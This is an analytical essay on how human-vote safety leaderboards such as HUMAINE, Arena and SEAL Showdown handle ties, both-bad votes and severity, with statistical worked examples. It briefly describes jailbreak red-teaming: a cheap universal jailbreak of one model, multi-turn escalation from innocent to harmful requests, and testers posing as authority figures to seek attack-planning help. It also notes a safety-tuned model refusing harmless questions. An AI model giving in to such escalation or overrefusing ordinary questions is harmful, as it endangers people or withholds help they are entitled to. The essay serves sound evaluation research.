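The tie rates for communication style and task performance fell between the two extremes. In every age group, 17–20% of votes on communication style were ties. On task performance, the rate rose from 32% among 18-to-34-year-olds to 39% among people aged 55 and over. Older people also called more ties on the overall winner, 12.5% compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

Petrova and colleagues suggest that younger people have clearer expectations of what AI should do. Or older people may be less willing to name a winner when they are unsure. *The State of HUMAINE*, Prolific's June 2026 update on the project, suggests that willingness to call a tie is partly a personal habit.

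Prolific tried to predict whether a person would pick a winner or call a tie. It scored the predictions by AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen decisive vote was rated more likely to be decisive than a randomly chosen tie. Guessing would score 0.5, and the first predictions scored 0.56. Adding the person's voting history raised the score to between 0.65 and 0.70. One person might therefore call a tie between two answers while another picks a winner, even if both read them carefully.

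The ranking uses the same tie parameter for all ages, so the census weighting adjusts for which models older people prefer but not for how readily they call ties.

### Similar models or untested models?

Petrova and colleagues offer two explanations for the 65% tie rate. The AI models may have become similarly safe, or safety may be hard to judge in open conversation because it rarely comes up. They lean towards the second, and Prolific's first announcement had already suggested that the safety question might not have applied to a large proportion of conversations.

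We can't settle this from the tie rate alone. Suppose people always call a tie when nothing in the conversation tests trust or safety. If half of the conversations tested these qualities, 30% of the votes on that half would have to be ties to give 65% overall, so people would usually see a difference when a conversation tested them. If every conversation tested them, 65% of the votes on such conversations would be ties, so people would usually see no difference.

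The topics make the second explanation plausible. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 classified 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9%, but the next four were sport, technology, cooking and the creative arts. Requests for personal advice made up 10.5% of the conversations. Information seeking can still be harmful, since someone asking about chest pain could get a dangerous answer.

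About 35% of voters picked a winner on trust, ethics and safety, but at most 23% of the conversations were about health or asked for personal advice. So at least a third of these decisive votes must have come from other conversations. Some of those voters may have caught a model inventing a football score, which is a good reason to trust the model less but little evidence of whether it would help someone make a weapon.

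Direct tests suggest that models haven't converged on every aspect of safety. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports the results of attempts by the research organisation FAR.AI to get past the safeguards of four recent models. An attack that extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area tested cost $58 to develop. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works across many harmful requests. They estimate that finding one in the same way would cost more than $14,000.

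The original survey didn't cover these models, and a model's resistance to determined attackers is only one part of its safety. Still, two models could be equally safe when people ask about pasta and differ greatly when someone asks for help with something dangerous. Petrova's two explanations could then both be right, each for different conversations.

Assigning people at random to open conversation or to prompts that test safety could help separate the two explanations. A much lower tie rate on the safety prompts would support the second explanation. A similar tie rate would be harder to interpret, because voters might not notice the differences.

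An easier check is to compare tie rates between topics, since the team released the votes with information about each conversation. In Prolific's June update, some people preferred one model overall but named the other as better on trust, ethics and safety. These votes were concentrated in conversations about health, law, relationships and religion, where a bad answer could do real harm. People seem to judge trust separately from their overall preference on topics where they have a reason to.

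### Is trust the same as safety?

The survey question covers a model's reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety, which can conflict. A model that gives a clear, accurate answer to a dangerous question may be more reliable but less safe than one that refuses, and a voter who notices both might vote for a tie.

Petrova's team grouped these qualities together after a pilot study of 514 people in the US. Each person did six everyday tasks, each with a different AI model, and rated the models on 30 scales. The team then used factor analysis to find ratings that rise and fall together, which may reflect the same underlying quality. Trust and safety formed a relatively distinct group, though it still correlated with general performance. The group's eight ratings had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.925, which implies an average correlation of about 0.6 between pairs of ratings.

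The pilot barely tested safety. The tasks included planning meals, choosing presents and following up on a job application. A bad answer about dietary restrictions or day trading could do some damage, but no task required participants to ask for anything dangerous. None of the scales listed in the paper mentions safety or harm, and the closest are about ethical alignment, bias and transparency. The pilot therefore can't show whether the models people trust also refuse dangerous requests, such as a stalker's request for help.

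People may also let their overall impression of a model influence every answer, which Prolific calls a halo effect. When Prolific analysed the five ratings together in 2026, a single factor explained 65% of the variation (the match with the tie rate is a coincidence). If people who enjoy a model's style also mark it as safer, some of the decisive votes on safety reflect style instead.

The measures gave very different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) reports that an AI judge placed all three versions in the top five of 54 models for how trustworthy their statements were, while human voters ranked them 19th, 33rd and 34th on trust and ethics. Sol, which had withstood FAR.AI's attacks, ranked 34th. The voters may have noticed something the AI judge missed, but a halo effect could also have lowered the trust ratings, since Bhatia found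 that the family lost votes mostly for being brief and lacking warmth.

People can also trust unsafe advice. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), 300 people rated medical answers from doctors and from an AI model, and couldn't effectively tell them apart. They rated AI answers that physicians had labelled inaccurate about as highly as the doctors' answers. If the study had asked which answer was more trustworthy and allowed ties, many participants might have voted for a tie between a doctor's answer and an inaccurate AI answer.

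Prolific now has a separate project, HUMAINE Health, that could help measure this problem. According to Prolific's *Leaderboards*, it looks at how the public judges AI health advice and has practising clinicians check advice from the same models.

### What "69% trust" measured

The top-ranked model on trust has changed several times. In the first results, from September 2025, xAI's Grok-3 led slightly. Tom's Guide's *27 AI models were ranked by the public and ChatGPT came 8th* called this "somewhat ironic" because of the model's recent safety problems. Prolific advised caution because the trust votes were so noisy. The later paper, with one more model and about 2,600 more comparisons, ranked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first.

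When Google's Gemini 3 Pro joined the leaderboard, VentureBeat reported that its trust score had "surged from 16% to 69%", where the 16% was Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. The 69% is how often the new model ranked first on trust, ethics and safety, not the share of people who trusted it. VentureBeat describes the figure both as a rate across demographic subgroups and as a probability. It can't be the share of the 22 subgroups in which the model ranked first, because 15 subgroups would be 68% and 16 would be 73%. It is probably the estimated chance that the model is the best of all those tested, which the leaderboard shows in a column called "P(best)".

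A model doesn't need a large lead to have a good chance of being the best. With only two contenders, a lead of half a standard error would give the leader a 69% chance. With more contenders, the lead has to be larger to give the same chance, and that still leaves almost one chance in three that another model is the best. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 16% chance of being the best, though the paper had ranked it first on trust, which suggests that very little separated the leading models.

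By July 2026 the leaderboard had 54 models, and Bhatia was still warning readers not to give much weight to gaps on trust, where most matchups were close to even. Each GPT-5.6 model had about 1,100 comparisons. If 65% of the votes on trust were still ties, each model would have about 385 decisive votes and a margin of error of five percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish 33rd place from 34th.

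Bhatia also reports that about four in ten votes on task performance were ties, because most models can handle everyday questions well, according to Bhatia. Safety votes could be tied for a similar reason, if most models handle everyday conversations safely. If so, adding more everyday conversations would make the ranking more precise without showing how the models behave when a conversation becomes dangerous.

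### Choosing prompts that test safety

Petrova and colleagues recommend keeping pairwise comparisons but using scenarios that test how models handle sensitive topics, ethical boundaries and requests for high-stakes advice. They expect these scenarios to give a much stronger signal than open conversation.

TSArena, short for The Safety Arena, is a public voting site that does something similar. It gives two models the same adversarial prompt, written to draw out a harmful answer. Visitors see both answers without the models' names and vote for the model that handled the situation better. The site launched with 500 battles in 12 categories, including self-harm, financial fraud, medical misinformation and child safety.

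This avoids some of HUMAINE's problems. Every prompt is meant to test safety, so fewer ties should come from answers about sport or recipes, and voters aren't judging refusals of their own requests. But the prompts still have to be hard enough to separate the models, and the site's founders warn that voters may prefer a confident-sounding refusal to a more thoughtful one.

It isn't clear whether TSArena allows ties or how it turns votes into a ranking. I would want to know both before relying on its results.

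There are also few battles, about 42 per category before they are divided among pairs of models. If each battle is one vote, 500 battles wouldn't be enough to reliably detect a 55-to-45 split between even two models, which takes 784 decisive votes. If many people vote on each battle, there could be enough votes, but the ranking would still depend on a few dozen situations per category.

Adversarial prompts also test a different kind of safety from ordinary prompts. The model that best resists fraudsters may not be the one that best answers a worried parent, so an evaluator should report results for hostile and ordinary users separately.

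A model might also refuse at first and give in after a few messages. Prolific's *Alignment Leaderboard* tests for this by having an AI agent play the user and keep pressing the model over several turns, for example by starting with innocent requests and gradually making them more harmful. An AI judge then scores each conversation from one to five. Two models that give in would both get low scores, whereas on HUMAINE's ballot they might tie.

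Prolific compared the judge's scores with those of 50 people and found a strong correlation of 0.84. The judge was much less reliable at identifying specific failures, which is a serious weakness in a safety test, where the rare failures matter most. Prolific measured this with the F1 score, which runs from zero to one and falls when a judge misses failures or raises false alarms. The judge scored 0.66 on the criteria for passing but 0.33 on the criteria for failing, which Prolific attributes to failures being less common.

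The choice of judge can also affect how many models seem safe. A conversation passes if it scores at least four. Claude Opus 4.5 gave about 450 conversations an average score of 4.06, while GPT-5.2 gave the same conversations an average of 3.43, although the two judges ranked them in largely the same order.

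## Safer than another model is not the same as safe

Prolific's judges scored each conversation against a fixed scale, so two bad models could both fail. A ranking built from votes gives only the gaps between models, so it has no failing mark. To find out whether the top model is safe, evaluators have to ask voters for a different kind of judgement. But people's idea of an acceptable answer can change within months.

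### One ranking for two very different pairs

Suppose two evaluators each collect 1,000 safety votes on their own pair of models, A and B. Both get 210 votes for A, 140 for B and 650 ties. They also ask everyone who chose a tie what they meant.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| A safer | 210 | 210 |
| B safer | 140 | 140 |
| Tie, both safe | 600 | 50 |
| Tie, both unsafe | 50 | 600 |

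Each method described so far gives the same result for both pairs. The half-win rule gives A 535 points and B 465. The Davidson and Rao-Kupper likelihoods depend only on the three totals, so a tie between two harmful answers has the same effect as a tie between two harmless ones. In both pairs, A leads by 24, 70 or 43 Elo points, depending on the method. Extra tie parameters don't help, because they describe how often models tie and not the reasons for the ties.

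The answers about ties do put limits on how often A was unsafe, provided that voters judge safety correctly. In the first pair, A was unsafe in the 50 both-unsafe ties and safe in the 600 both-safe ties. The other 350 votes record only which answer was safer. A could have won with a dangerous answer if B's was worse, or lost with a safe one if B's was even more careful. Anywhere from none to all of those 350 answers from A could therefore have been unsafe:

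$$\frac{50}{1000} = 5\% \;\le\; \text{A's share of unsafe answers} \;\le\; \frac{50 + 210 + 140}{1000} = 40\%$$

For the second pair, the limits are 600/1000 and 950/1000, or 60% and 95%. The second A is therefore more dangerous than the first A could be, although their rankings are identical. Without the question about ties, the limits would be 0% and 100% for both.

The gap between the limits equals the share of decisive votes, here 35 percentage points. A tie between evenly matched models adds almost no information to a ranking. But once voters say what they meant by a tie, it shows whether the two answers were safe, which a decisive vote doesn't show for either answer. With the 10% tie rate that HUMAINE found for the overall winner, the limits would be 90 points apart.

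The votes don't even show that A gives fewer unsafe answers than B. Suppose that in all 210 of A's wins in the first pair, both answers were safe and A's warning was slightly clearer, while in all 140 of B's wins, A gave dangerous help and B didn't. A would then be unsafe in 190 of the 1,000 comparisons and B in 50, but every method would still put A first.

### What leaderboards do with both-bad votes

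Since April 2023, Arena's voters have been able to say that both answers are bad. Chen and colleagues found that 17.0% of about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 were both-bad votes and 18.7% were plain ties, for a total of 35.7%. That total probably explains why Ameli and colleagues put ties at over a third of Arena's data in their slides, although they gave only 20.4% in their paper.

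LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* lists "tie" and "both_bad" as different outcomes, but the distinction seems to disappear in the ranking. Arena's earlier code, FastChat, labelled both-bad votes "tie (bothbad)" and counted them like other ties. LMArena's announcement of the newer software doesn't explain how both-bad votes enter the calculation, though Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) invites anyone to audit the leaderboard with the open code and released data. Arena's newer votes from ordinary chat sessions don't include a both-bad verdict.

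Researchers treat Arena's both-bad votes in different ways. Chen and colleagues counted each one as half a win for each model in their own ratings. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* records a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a both-bad vote as 0, the same as a loss. That is reasonable for recording whether a model satisfied the voter, but it would distort a Bradley-Terry fit, where a loss for one model is a win for the other. In the second pair above, scoring the 600 both-unsafe votes as losses for A would put B ahead by 205 Elo points. Recording a loss for both models wouldn't help, because it would also give both a win.

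Leaving these votes out would make the more dangerous models look further apart, simply because more of their ties would be dropped. Under the half-win rule, A's lead would then be 26 points in the first pair and 61 in the second.

SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard run by the data company Scale AI, lets voters make the same distinction but doesn't use it in the ranking. While people chat with a model, the site occasionally offers them a comparison with a second one. They can choose the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad". According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the ranking uses only three values: 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. The report doesn't specify how both-bad votes are scored, but only 0.5 fits, which would make them equal to both-good votes.

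After a tie, the conversation continues from the answer given by the model the person was already using. If a both-bad vote counts as a tie here too, the person continues from an answer they have just rejected.

Scale AI also fixes the score of one model, Llama 4 Maverick, at 1000 as an anchor. This makes the scores easier to read but doesn't show whether any model is good enough. GPT-5 Chat led the September 2025 leaderboard with a score of 1112.6, so it would get about 66% of the points against Llama 4 Maverick after adjustments for style. If every model became equally more dangerous, Llama 4 Maverick would still score 1000.

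Voters on either site can choose "both bad" because two answers are wrong, dull or unhelpful, so the vote isn't a safety verdict. The difference between a bad answer and an unsafe one matters most when models refuse too much, as an experiment with a similar ballot illustrates. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained versions of Meta's LLaMA model with different numbers of examples of safe behaviour. Two of the researchers compared the answers without knowing which version each came from, and could say that both were poor, both were good or one was better.

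With 2,000 safety examples, the model was overly cautious on more than half of a set of harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds. A judgement of "both poor" could easily mean that both models needlessly refused a question like that, or it could mean that both gave criminal instructions in response to a malicious request.

Bianchi and colleagues also checked the original model's answers to 50 malicious requests individually and judged 44 unsafe. Wins and losses could not have shown how dangerous the model was, because they only compare it with other models. A competitor might have beaten it comfortably while still giving 40 unsafe answers.

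### Adding the line between safe and unsafe

Psychologists have the same problem when they measure what people like. Ulf Böckenholt explains in *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (2004) that someone can judge one item more positively than another without finding either attractive. Comparisons can't identify the origin of the scale, the point where liking turns into disliking. Böckenholt proposes three methods that may locate it, and argues that knowing it makes people's value judgements easier to interpret.

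For safety, the natural origin is the line between safe and unsafe answers. One way to find it is to treat the line as an extra competitor with a weight of 1, and therefore a strength of zero. In the simplest version, each answer faces the line separately, and A's answer is safe with probability *w*<sub>A</sub>/(*w*<sub>A</sub> + 1). If one answer is safe and the other isn't, the voter picks the safe one. If both fall on the same side, the voter calls a tie and says which side it was. The four options then have these probabilities:

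$$\begin{aligned}
P(\text{both safe}) &= \frac{w_A w_B}{(w_A + 1)(w_B + 1)} \\
P(A \text{ wins}) &= \frac{w_A}{(w_A + 1)(w_B + 1)} \\
P(B \text{ wins}) &= \frac{w_B}{(w_A + 1)(w_B + 1)} \\
P(\text{both unsafe}) &= \frac{1}{(w_A + 1)(w_B + 1)}
\end{aligned}$$

Dividing the second equation by the third gives *w*<sub>A</sub>/*w*<sub>B</sub>, so the decisive votes still follow the Bradley-Terry model. The gap between A and B means the same as before, but each model now also has a distance from the line.

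In the first pair, A's answer was safe in the 600 both-safe ties and, under this model, in A's 210 wins, for a total of 810 safe answers out of 1,000. B gave 600 + 140 = 740 safe answers. The same sums for the second pair give 260 and 190.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between A and B | 70 Elo points | 70 Elo points |
| A's position | 252 above the line | 182 below the line |
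| B's position | 182 above the line | 252 below the line |
| A's unsafe answers | 19% | 74% |
| B's unsafe answers | 26% | 81% |

An ordinary tie button wouldn't be enough to produce this table. The two pairs have the same number of wins, losses and ties, because exchanging safe and unsafe answers and swapping A with B turns one pair into the other. Under this model, a high tie rate shows that the AI models are far from the line between safe and unsafe, but not which side they are on.

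### What a plain win leaves unknown

The weak point is the assumption that voters pick a winner only when one answer is safe and the other isn't. In the sleeping-pill example, two voters named a winner although both answers might have been safe. Others might pick the less detailed of two bomb recipes. A win for A can therefore happen in three ways:

$$\begin{aligned}
P(A \text{ wins}) = {} & P(A \text{ safe},\ B \text{ unsafe}) \\
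& + P(\text{both safe},\ A \text{ picked}) \\
& + P(\text{both unsafe},\ A \text{ picked})
\end{aligned}$$

The ballot records only the total, so more votes make the total more precise but don't show how it divides into the three parts. The 19% in the table therefore depends on an assumption about voters, but the range of 5% to 40% doesn't.

The evaluator could narrow the range by telling voters to choose "both unsafe" whenever neither answer is acceptable, even if one is worse. Chen and colleagues model Arena's voters as behaving this way. If voters follow the instruction, a winning answer is always safe, so A's unsafe answers in the first pair can come only from the 50 both-unsafe ties and B's 140 wins. The share of unsafe answers is then between 5% and 19% for A, and between 5% and 26% for B. But the evaluator would no longer learn which of two harmful answers voters thought was worse,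 and couldn't tell from the votes whether they had followed the instruction.

A better solution is to ask whether each answer is safe. Chen and colleagues recommend combining a forced choice with a separate judgement of acceptability. For safety, the comparison should probably keep the tie option, since people with no preference would otherwise add random votes. The comparison can pick up small differences between two safe answers or two unsafe ones, and the separate judgements show how many answers were unsafe.

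Asking everyone two more questions takes time, but asking a random sample may be enough. In the first pair, the uncertainty comes from the 350 decisive votes. If the evaluator asks about A's answer after 70 of these votes, chosen at random, the margin of error for A's share of unsafe answers among decisive votes is at most 12 percentage points. Decisive votes are 35% of the total, so the margin of error for A's overall share is only about four points either way. Without the sample, the range is 35 points wide.

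Voters could also compare each model's answers with saved reference answers. For the sleeping-pill question, experts might choose an answer that is only just acceptable, with a warning about alcohol but no advice to get help. A model that beats such answers 90% of the time usually meets the experts' standard. Voters only have to make comparisons, which suits those who find it hard to say what counts as acceptable. The method only works for prompts that have a reference answer, and the experts have to agree on what is just acceptable.

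None of these methods removes the effect of the prompts, so the evaluator still has to report the prompts used to measure the share of unsafe answers.

### The same line in training

AI developers have used this idea to train models as well as to test them. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues adapted reinforcement learning from human feedback, which improves a model by rewarding the kinds of answers people prefer. They collected separate judgements about helpfulness and harm. For harm, people compared two answers to the same prompt and also labelled each one safe or unsafe.

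The team used both kinds of judgement to train a cost model, a second AI model that estimates how harmful an answer is. If *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the costs of two answers, the probabilities are

$$\begin{aligned}
P(\text{answer 1 is more harmful}) &= \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C_1 - C_2)}} \\
P(\text{answer 1 is unsafe}) &= \frac{1}{1 + e^{-C_1}}
\end{aligned}$$

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model, except that a higher number means a worse answer. The second is the same formula with *C*₂ set to zero, as if answer 1 were being compared with an imaginary answer exactly on the line between safe and unsafe. Answer 1 has an 88% chance of being labelled unsafe if *C*₁ is 2, and a 12% chance if *C*₁ is −2.

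Comparisons alone would have been enough to rank the answers, but the next stage of training also required a fixed zero point. That stage rewarded the model for being helpful while keeping its average cost below a limit, and the limit would be meaningless if every cost could shift up or down by the same amount.

People labelled every answer, so the cost model has the information that a plain win doesn't provide. It also scores individual answers, so it can place the same model on different sides of the line for different prompts. But limiting the average cost can still allow a very harmful answer. Nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 average −0.8, which is below zero. A safety evaluator who reports only a model's average distance from the line could hide the same kind of failure.

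### Grading against a written standard

Another option is to check each answer against written rules instead of comparing it with another model's. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, works this way. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, tests models with 12,000 hidden prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy. A group of AI judges labels each answer as violating the rules or not, and the share of violations determines the model's grade.

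Counting violations solves the problem of ties, because two harmful answers count as two violations and two harmless answers count as none. On 1,000 prompts, models with 190 and 740 unsafe answers would have violation rates of 19% and 74%, even if neither had been compared with another model.

Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed threshold. A model earns it by violating the standard in fewer than 0.1% of its answers. The four lower grades compare the model with a reference system built from openly available models. "Good", for example, means between half and one and a half times as many violations as the reference. If the reference system violates the standard in 1% of answers, a model that also does so in 1% gets "Good". If MLCommons later chose a better reference with a rate of 0.5%, the same model would drop to "Fair" because it would have twice as many violations as the reference.

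Judges also have to be very accurate to test a model against a limit of 0.1%. If they wrongly flagged one safe answer in 100, a perfectly safe model would appear to have a violation rate of 1%, ten times the limit. Even if judges find no violations, an evaluator needs about 3,000 answers to be 95% confident that the true rate is under 0.1%. A few hundred votes per pair on a leaderboard are too few to support that claim, however carefully people vote.

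A fixed standard can still miss problems that people would notice. Version 1.0 used single prompts, so a model could pass by refusing at first, even if it would give in three messages later. The AI judges also look for violations of the written rules, whereas a voter might object to something the rules don't cover. An evaluator could use votes to find small differences between models, and use written rules to check whether any of them is safe enough.

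### When voters' standards rise

A line based on people's judgement moves when their standards change, and Arena's voters became stricter about models that had stayed the same. Chen and colleagues call these frozen models, which are either dated versions that developers don't change or open models with fixed weights. If the same two frozen models get more both-bad votes in June than in January, the cause must be a change in the voters, their questions or the way the site presents the models.

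The simplest evidence comes from 14 pairs that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024. The both-bad share rose in every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall, even though the earlier and later votes were only about five months apart on average. The team then estimated the trend in several other ways.

| Votes compared | Rise in both-bad votes, percentage points a month |
|---|---|
| All 2,231 pairs of frozen models | 1.71 |
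| The same, January to August 2024 only | 1.91 |
| Easy English questions with a single message | 1.30 |
| Same voter, over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

Harder questions don't seem to explain the rise, since it also appeared on easy ones, and adjusting for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty barely changed the main estimate. Adjusting for changes to the voting page gave estimates between 1.03 and 2.61. The rise also appeared within individual voters, so it wasn't only because stricter people joined the site, although newcomers were stricter too. Voters were identified by network address, so some may be several people.

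The additional both-bad votes replaced votes for a winner, while plain ties stayed about as common. When people picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about as often as before.

The models on Arena improved a great deal. A typical model from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet the both-bad share across the whole site was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, so someone who used it to track progress would have concluded that the models hadn't improved.

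A change of this size would be serious for a safety anchor. If each answer passes or fails separately, as in the simple model above, the rise from 15.5% to 23.3% is like moving the line up by about 63 Elo points, almost the whole gap between A and B. The same shift would raise the first A's share of unsafe answers from 19% to about 25%, even though A had not changed.

Voters' standards can also affect the scores in a ranking. Under the half-win rule, more both-bad votes pull the models' scores together. If plain ties make up 18.7% of votes and the decisive votes split 60 to 40, two models would be about 46 points apart when 15.5% of votes are both-bad and about 41 points apart when 23.3% are. Stricter voters would therefore shrink the lead without changing the order.

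Chen and colleagues also corrected for the change. Among 18 frozen models with many votes, 17 had a significant rise in both-bad votes. For each model, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that didn't include it and subtracted this from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Most of the drift was therefore common to all the models, as we would expect if the voters had changed.

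A safety evaluator could track changes in voters' standards more strictly by showing voters the same saved prompts and answers every month. Suppose voters call 20% of the saved answers unsafe in January and 26% in June. If they call 30% of a new model's answers unsafe in June, its rate by January's standard would be roughly 24%, six points lower. The saved answers need to include borderline cases, because voters would probably reject a bomb recipe in both months.

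Safety standards might not drift in the same way. Arena's voters could reject an answer for any reason, and better models may have raised their expectations of quality more than of safety. People might even become more tolerant of risky advice as they get used to it. The study also ends in August 2024, so it doesn't show whether the rise continued.

The team also could not tell whether voters demanded more or had become better at noticing flaws. On safety, the two explanations call for opposite responses. If voters become stricter about the same harmless joke, it makes sense to subtract the change. But if they learn that honey can give a baby botulism and start marking advice to feed babies honey as unsafe, the change corrects earlier mistakes and should be kept. Chen and colleagues suggest publishing one figure by a fixed standard and another by the current one, which would at least stop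 the correction from hiding what voters have learned.

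## Ordering harmful and borderline answers by severity

Sorting answers only into safe and unsafe treats all harmful answers alike. Suppose someone asks two models how to get revenge on a colleague. One suggests spreading a rumour, and the other explains how to tamper with the brakes on the colleague's car. Both answers are unsafe, but the second is much more dangerous, and a vote for a tie doesn't record that.

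Evaluators could discourage ties, or remove the tie button, whenever an answer is harmful. But forced votes may reflect the answers' length or tone instead of their safety.

### The case for always picking one

Two answers that help an attacker rarely help equally. One may name a method while the other lists every step. Length doesn't settle which helps more, since a long answer's steps may not work and a short answer can supply the one fact the attacker was missing. The same amount of help also does more damage if the target is a city's water supply than if it is a neighbour's fence. Equally severe answers should therefore be uncommon, and a voter who calls a tie may not have looked closely enough.

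Two large datasets from Peking University, built for training models to avoid harm, are based on this reasoning. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains 361,903 comparisons of how harmless two answers were. Most of the prompts were questions that people had written to provoke harmful replies. Paid annotators first checked each answer against 14 kinds of harm and labelled it safe or unsafe, then ranked the answers to each prompt. They labelled about 55% of the answers unsafe.

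The guidelines strongly discourage ties. Every safe answer must rank above every unsafe one. If two answers seem about equally safe, the one with more objective evidence, a more neutral stance or less legal risk ranks higher. Annotators who still can't decide should use their best judgement. The guidelines say completely equal answers "should be very rare", and annotators who find answers completely equal must add a note or mark their ranking as very uncertain.

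Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, added a severity level to each unsafe answer.

| Level | Possible harm | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or a limited effect on society, without breaking the law | The people affected |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, even death, possibly illegal | Government or professional agencies |
| Severe | Harm to whole groups, such as mass casualties or major economic losses | National or international bodies |

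Annotators must still order two answers at the same severity level unless their content is very similar. In one example, someone asks how to steal classified information from a government database. Both answers recommend targeted phishing emails, and both count as severe. The first also describes what an intruder could do once inside, while the second lists other ways to get in. The dataset marks the second as less harmful, but another annotator could reasonably object that it gives an attacker more options.

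The levels alone would be too coarse for a ranking, because they group together harms that any voter could put in order. The guidelines discuss an answer that tells a student to lure a classmate into an alley and beat him with an iron rod. They class this as minor harm because the injuries are unlikely to be life-threatening, although minor harm isn't supposed to involve breaking the law. Sorting household waste incorrectly is also classed as minor harm.

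Equal answers were also rare in this dataset because the team filtered out similar pairs. For each prompt, it generated ten candidates for the second answer and picked from the three least similar to the first. Annotators could also withdraw pairs that were nearly identical or needed expert knowledge to judge. A leaderboard that compares two leading models has no such filter, and many of its pairs may be almost identical refusals.

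### How well annotators agree on the order

In BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues report that annotators agreed 81.7% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 60.9% of the time on which answer was more harmless. If the second figure is the share of pairs that two annotators put in the same order, random guessing would produce 50% agreement.

Two simple explanations could account for 60.9% agreement between annotators. They might all see the right order in 22% of pairs and guess in the rest, or every pair might be equally hard, with each annotator getting the order right about 73% of the time. The first explanation would be a strong argument for a tie button, because most of the recorded orders would be guesses.

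Another result favours the second explanation. The team trained an AI model on the comparisons, and it predicted 74.4% of those it hadn't seen. A model can predict random guesses only half the time on average, so if 78% of the orders were guesses, even a perfect model would score only about 61%. However, the 74.4% and 78% figures come from different releases of the dataset, and some predictions were easy because one answer was safe and the other wasn't. The model may also have learned habits that annotators share, such as treating a longer warning as safer, which would let it predict their orders even when those orders were wrong.

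PKU-SafeRLHF has higher agreement, between 82% and 88% for every pairing of annotators, inspectors, managers, researchers and OpenAI's GPT-4. But Ji and colleagues don't give a separate figure for the safety order. Annotators also saw GPT-4's suggested labels and analysis before they decided, so some may have agreed because they had read the same suggestion.

Even a noisy order can be useful for training. BeaverTails trained one version of Alpaca-7B, a small open model, using both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. It trained other versions using classifiers that only estimated whether an answer fell into each harm category. GPT-4 judged the first version more harmless than the original model in 82.6% of comparisons, against 64.5% for the best of the others. This suggests that the order carries information that yes-or-no labels lack. Random errors in the order partly cancel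 out over thousands of comparisons, but errors that consistently favour one model do not, and they can distort a leaderboard.

### When forced votes decide the winner

Suppose voters see no difference in safety in a share *t* of comparisons, but the ballot makes them choose anyway. Let *p* be model A's share of the genuine preferences and *q* its share of the forced votes. Then

$$\text{A's observed share} = (1-t)p + tq$$

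If *t* is 0.65 and *p* is 0.60, A's observed share is 0.21 + 0.65*q*. When the forced votes split evenly, A gets 53.5%, the same average as under the half-win rule when voters can call a tie. A loses its lead once *q* falls below 0.29/0.65, or about 0.45. So B can come first if voters with no view on safety slightly prefer B's style, even though A won 60% of the votes from people who saw a difference.

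| Share of real ties | A's observed share if forced votes split evenly | A loses its lead if its share of forced votes is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | (A can't lose its lead) |
| 30% | 57% | 27% |
| 65% | 53.5% | 45% |
| 90% | 51% | 49% |

If real ties make up less than a sixth of the comparisons, A stays ahead even if every forced vote goes to B. At higher tie rates, forced votes can put B ahead, and collecting more votes then makes the wrong ranking look more certain. If A gets 40% of the forced votes at a tie rate of 65%, its observed share of all votes is 47%. With 10,000 independent votes, that would be six standard errors below an even split, and the evaluator would confidently report that B was safer.

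Forcing voters to choose is therefore least risky where they would rarely have called a tie. Experiments are needed to find out how often voters would call a tie for harmful answers, and what decides their votes when they have no preference.

### Security experts compare help with attacks

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test in which 25 people who had worked in defence, intelligence, law enforcement or security tried to get help planning violent attacks, for example by posing as authority figures. Each message went to both gpt-5-thinking and its predecessor o3, with the models' names hidden, and the testers rated which response was safer throughout the conversation. They judged gpt-5-thinking safer in 65.1% of comparisons (95% interval 63.7% to 66.5%).

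OpenAI attributes the result to the difference in how much detail the models gave and to a training method called safe completions. Older methods taught a model either to help fully or to refuse, depending on the request. Safe completions focus on the answer instead, so the model can explain a subject in general terms and leave out details that would help an attacker. The experts seem to have found meaningful differences in how useful the answers were, which supports the case for ordering them.

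A pass-or-fail test can miss such differences. On automated tests with violent requests and known tricks for getting past safeguards, gpt-5-thinking avoided unsafe answers 99.9% of the time and o3 99.2%. These tests used different prompts from the experts', but scores this close to 100% leave little room to show an improvement.

The experts' result is harder to interpret because the system card doesn't report ties. The two models' shares add up to 100%, which could mean that the experts had to pick one model, that OpenAI dropped the ties, or that it split them evenly. If it dropped them and the tie rate was as high as in HUMAINE, the experts would have judged gpt-5-thinking safer in only 23% of all comparisons.

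If the ballot forced a choice, votes on real ties could explain gpt-5-thinking's entire lead only if such ties were fairly common. Even if all of those votes went to gpt-5-thinking and the experts' genuine preferences were evenly split, at least 30% of the comparisons would have to be real ties for it to reach 65.1%.

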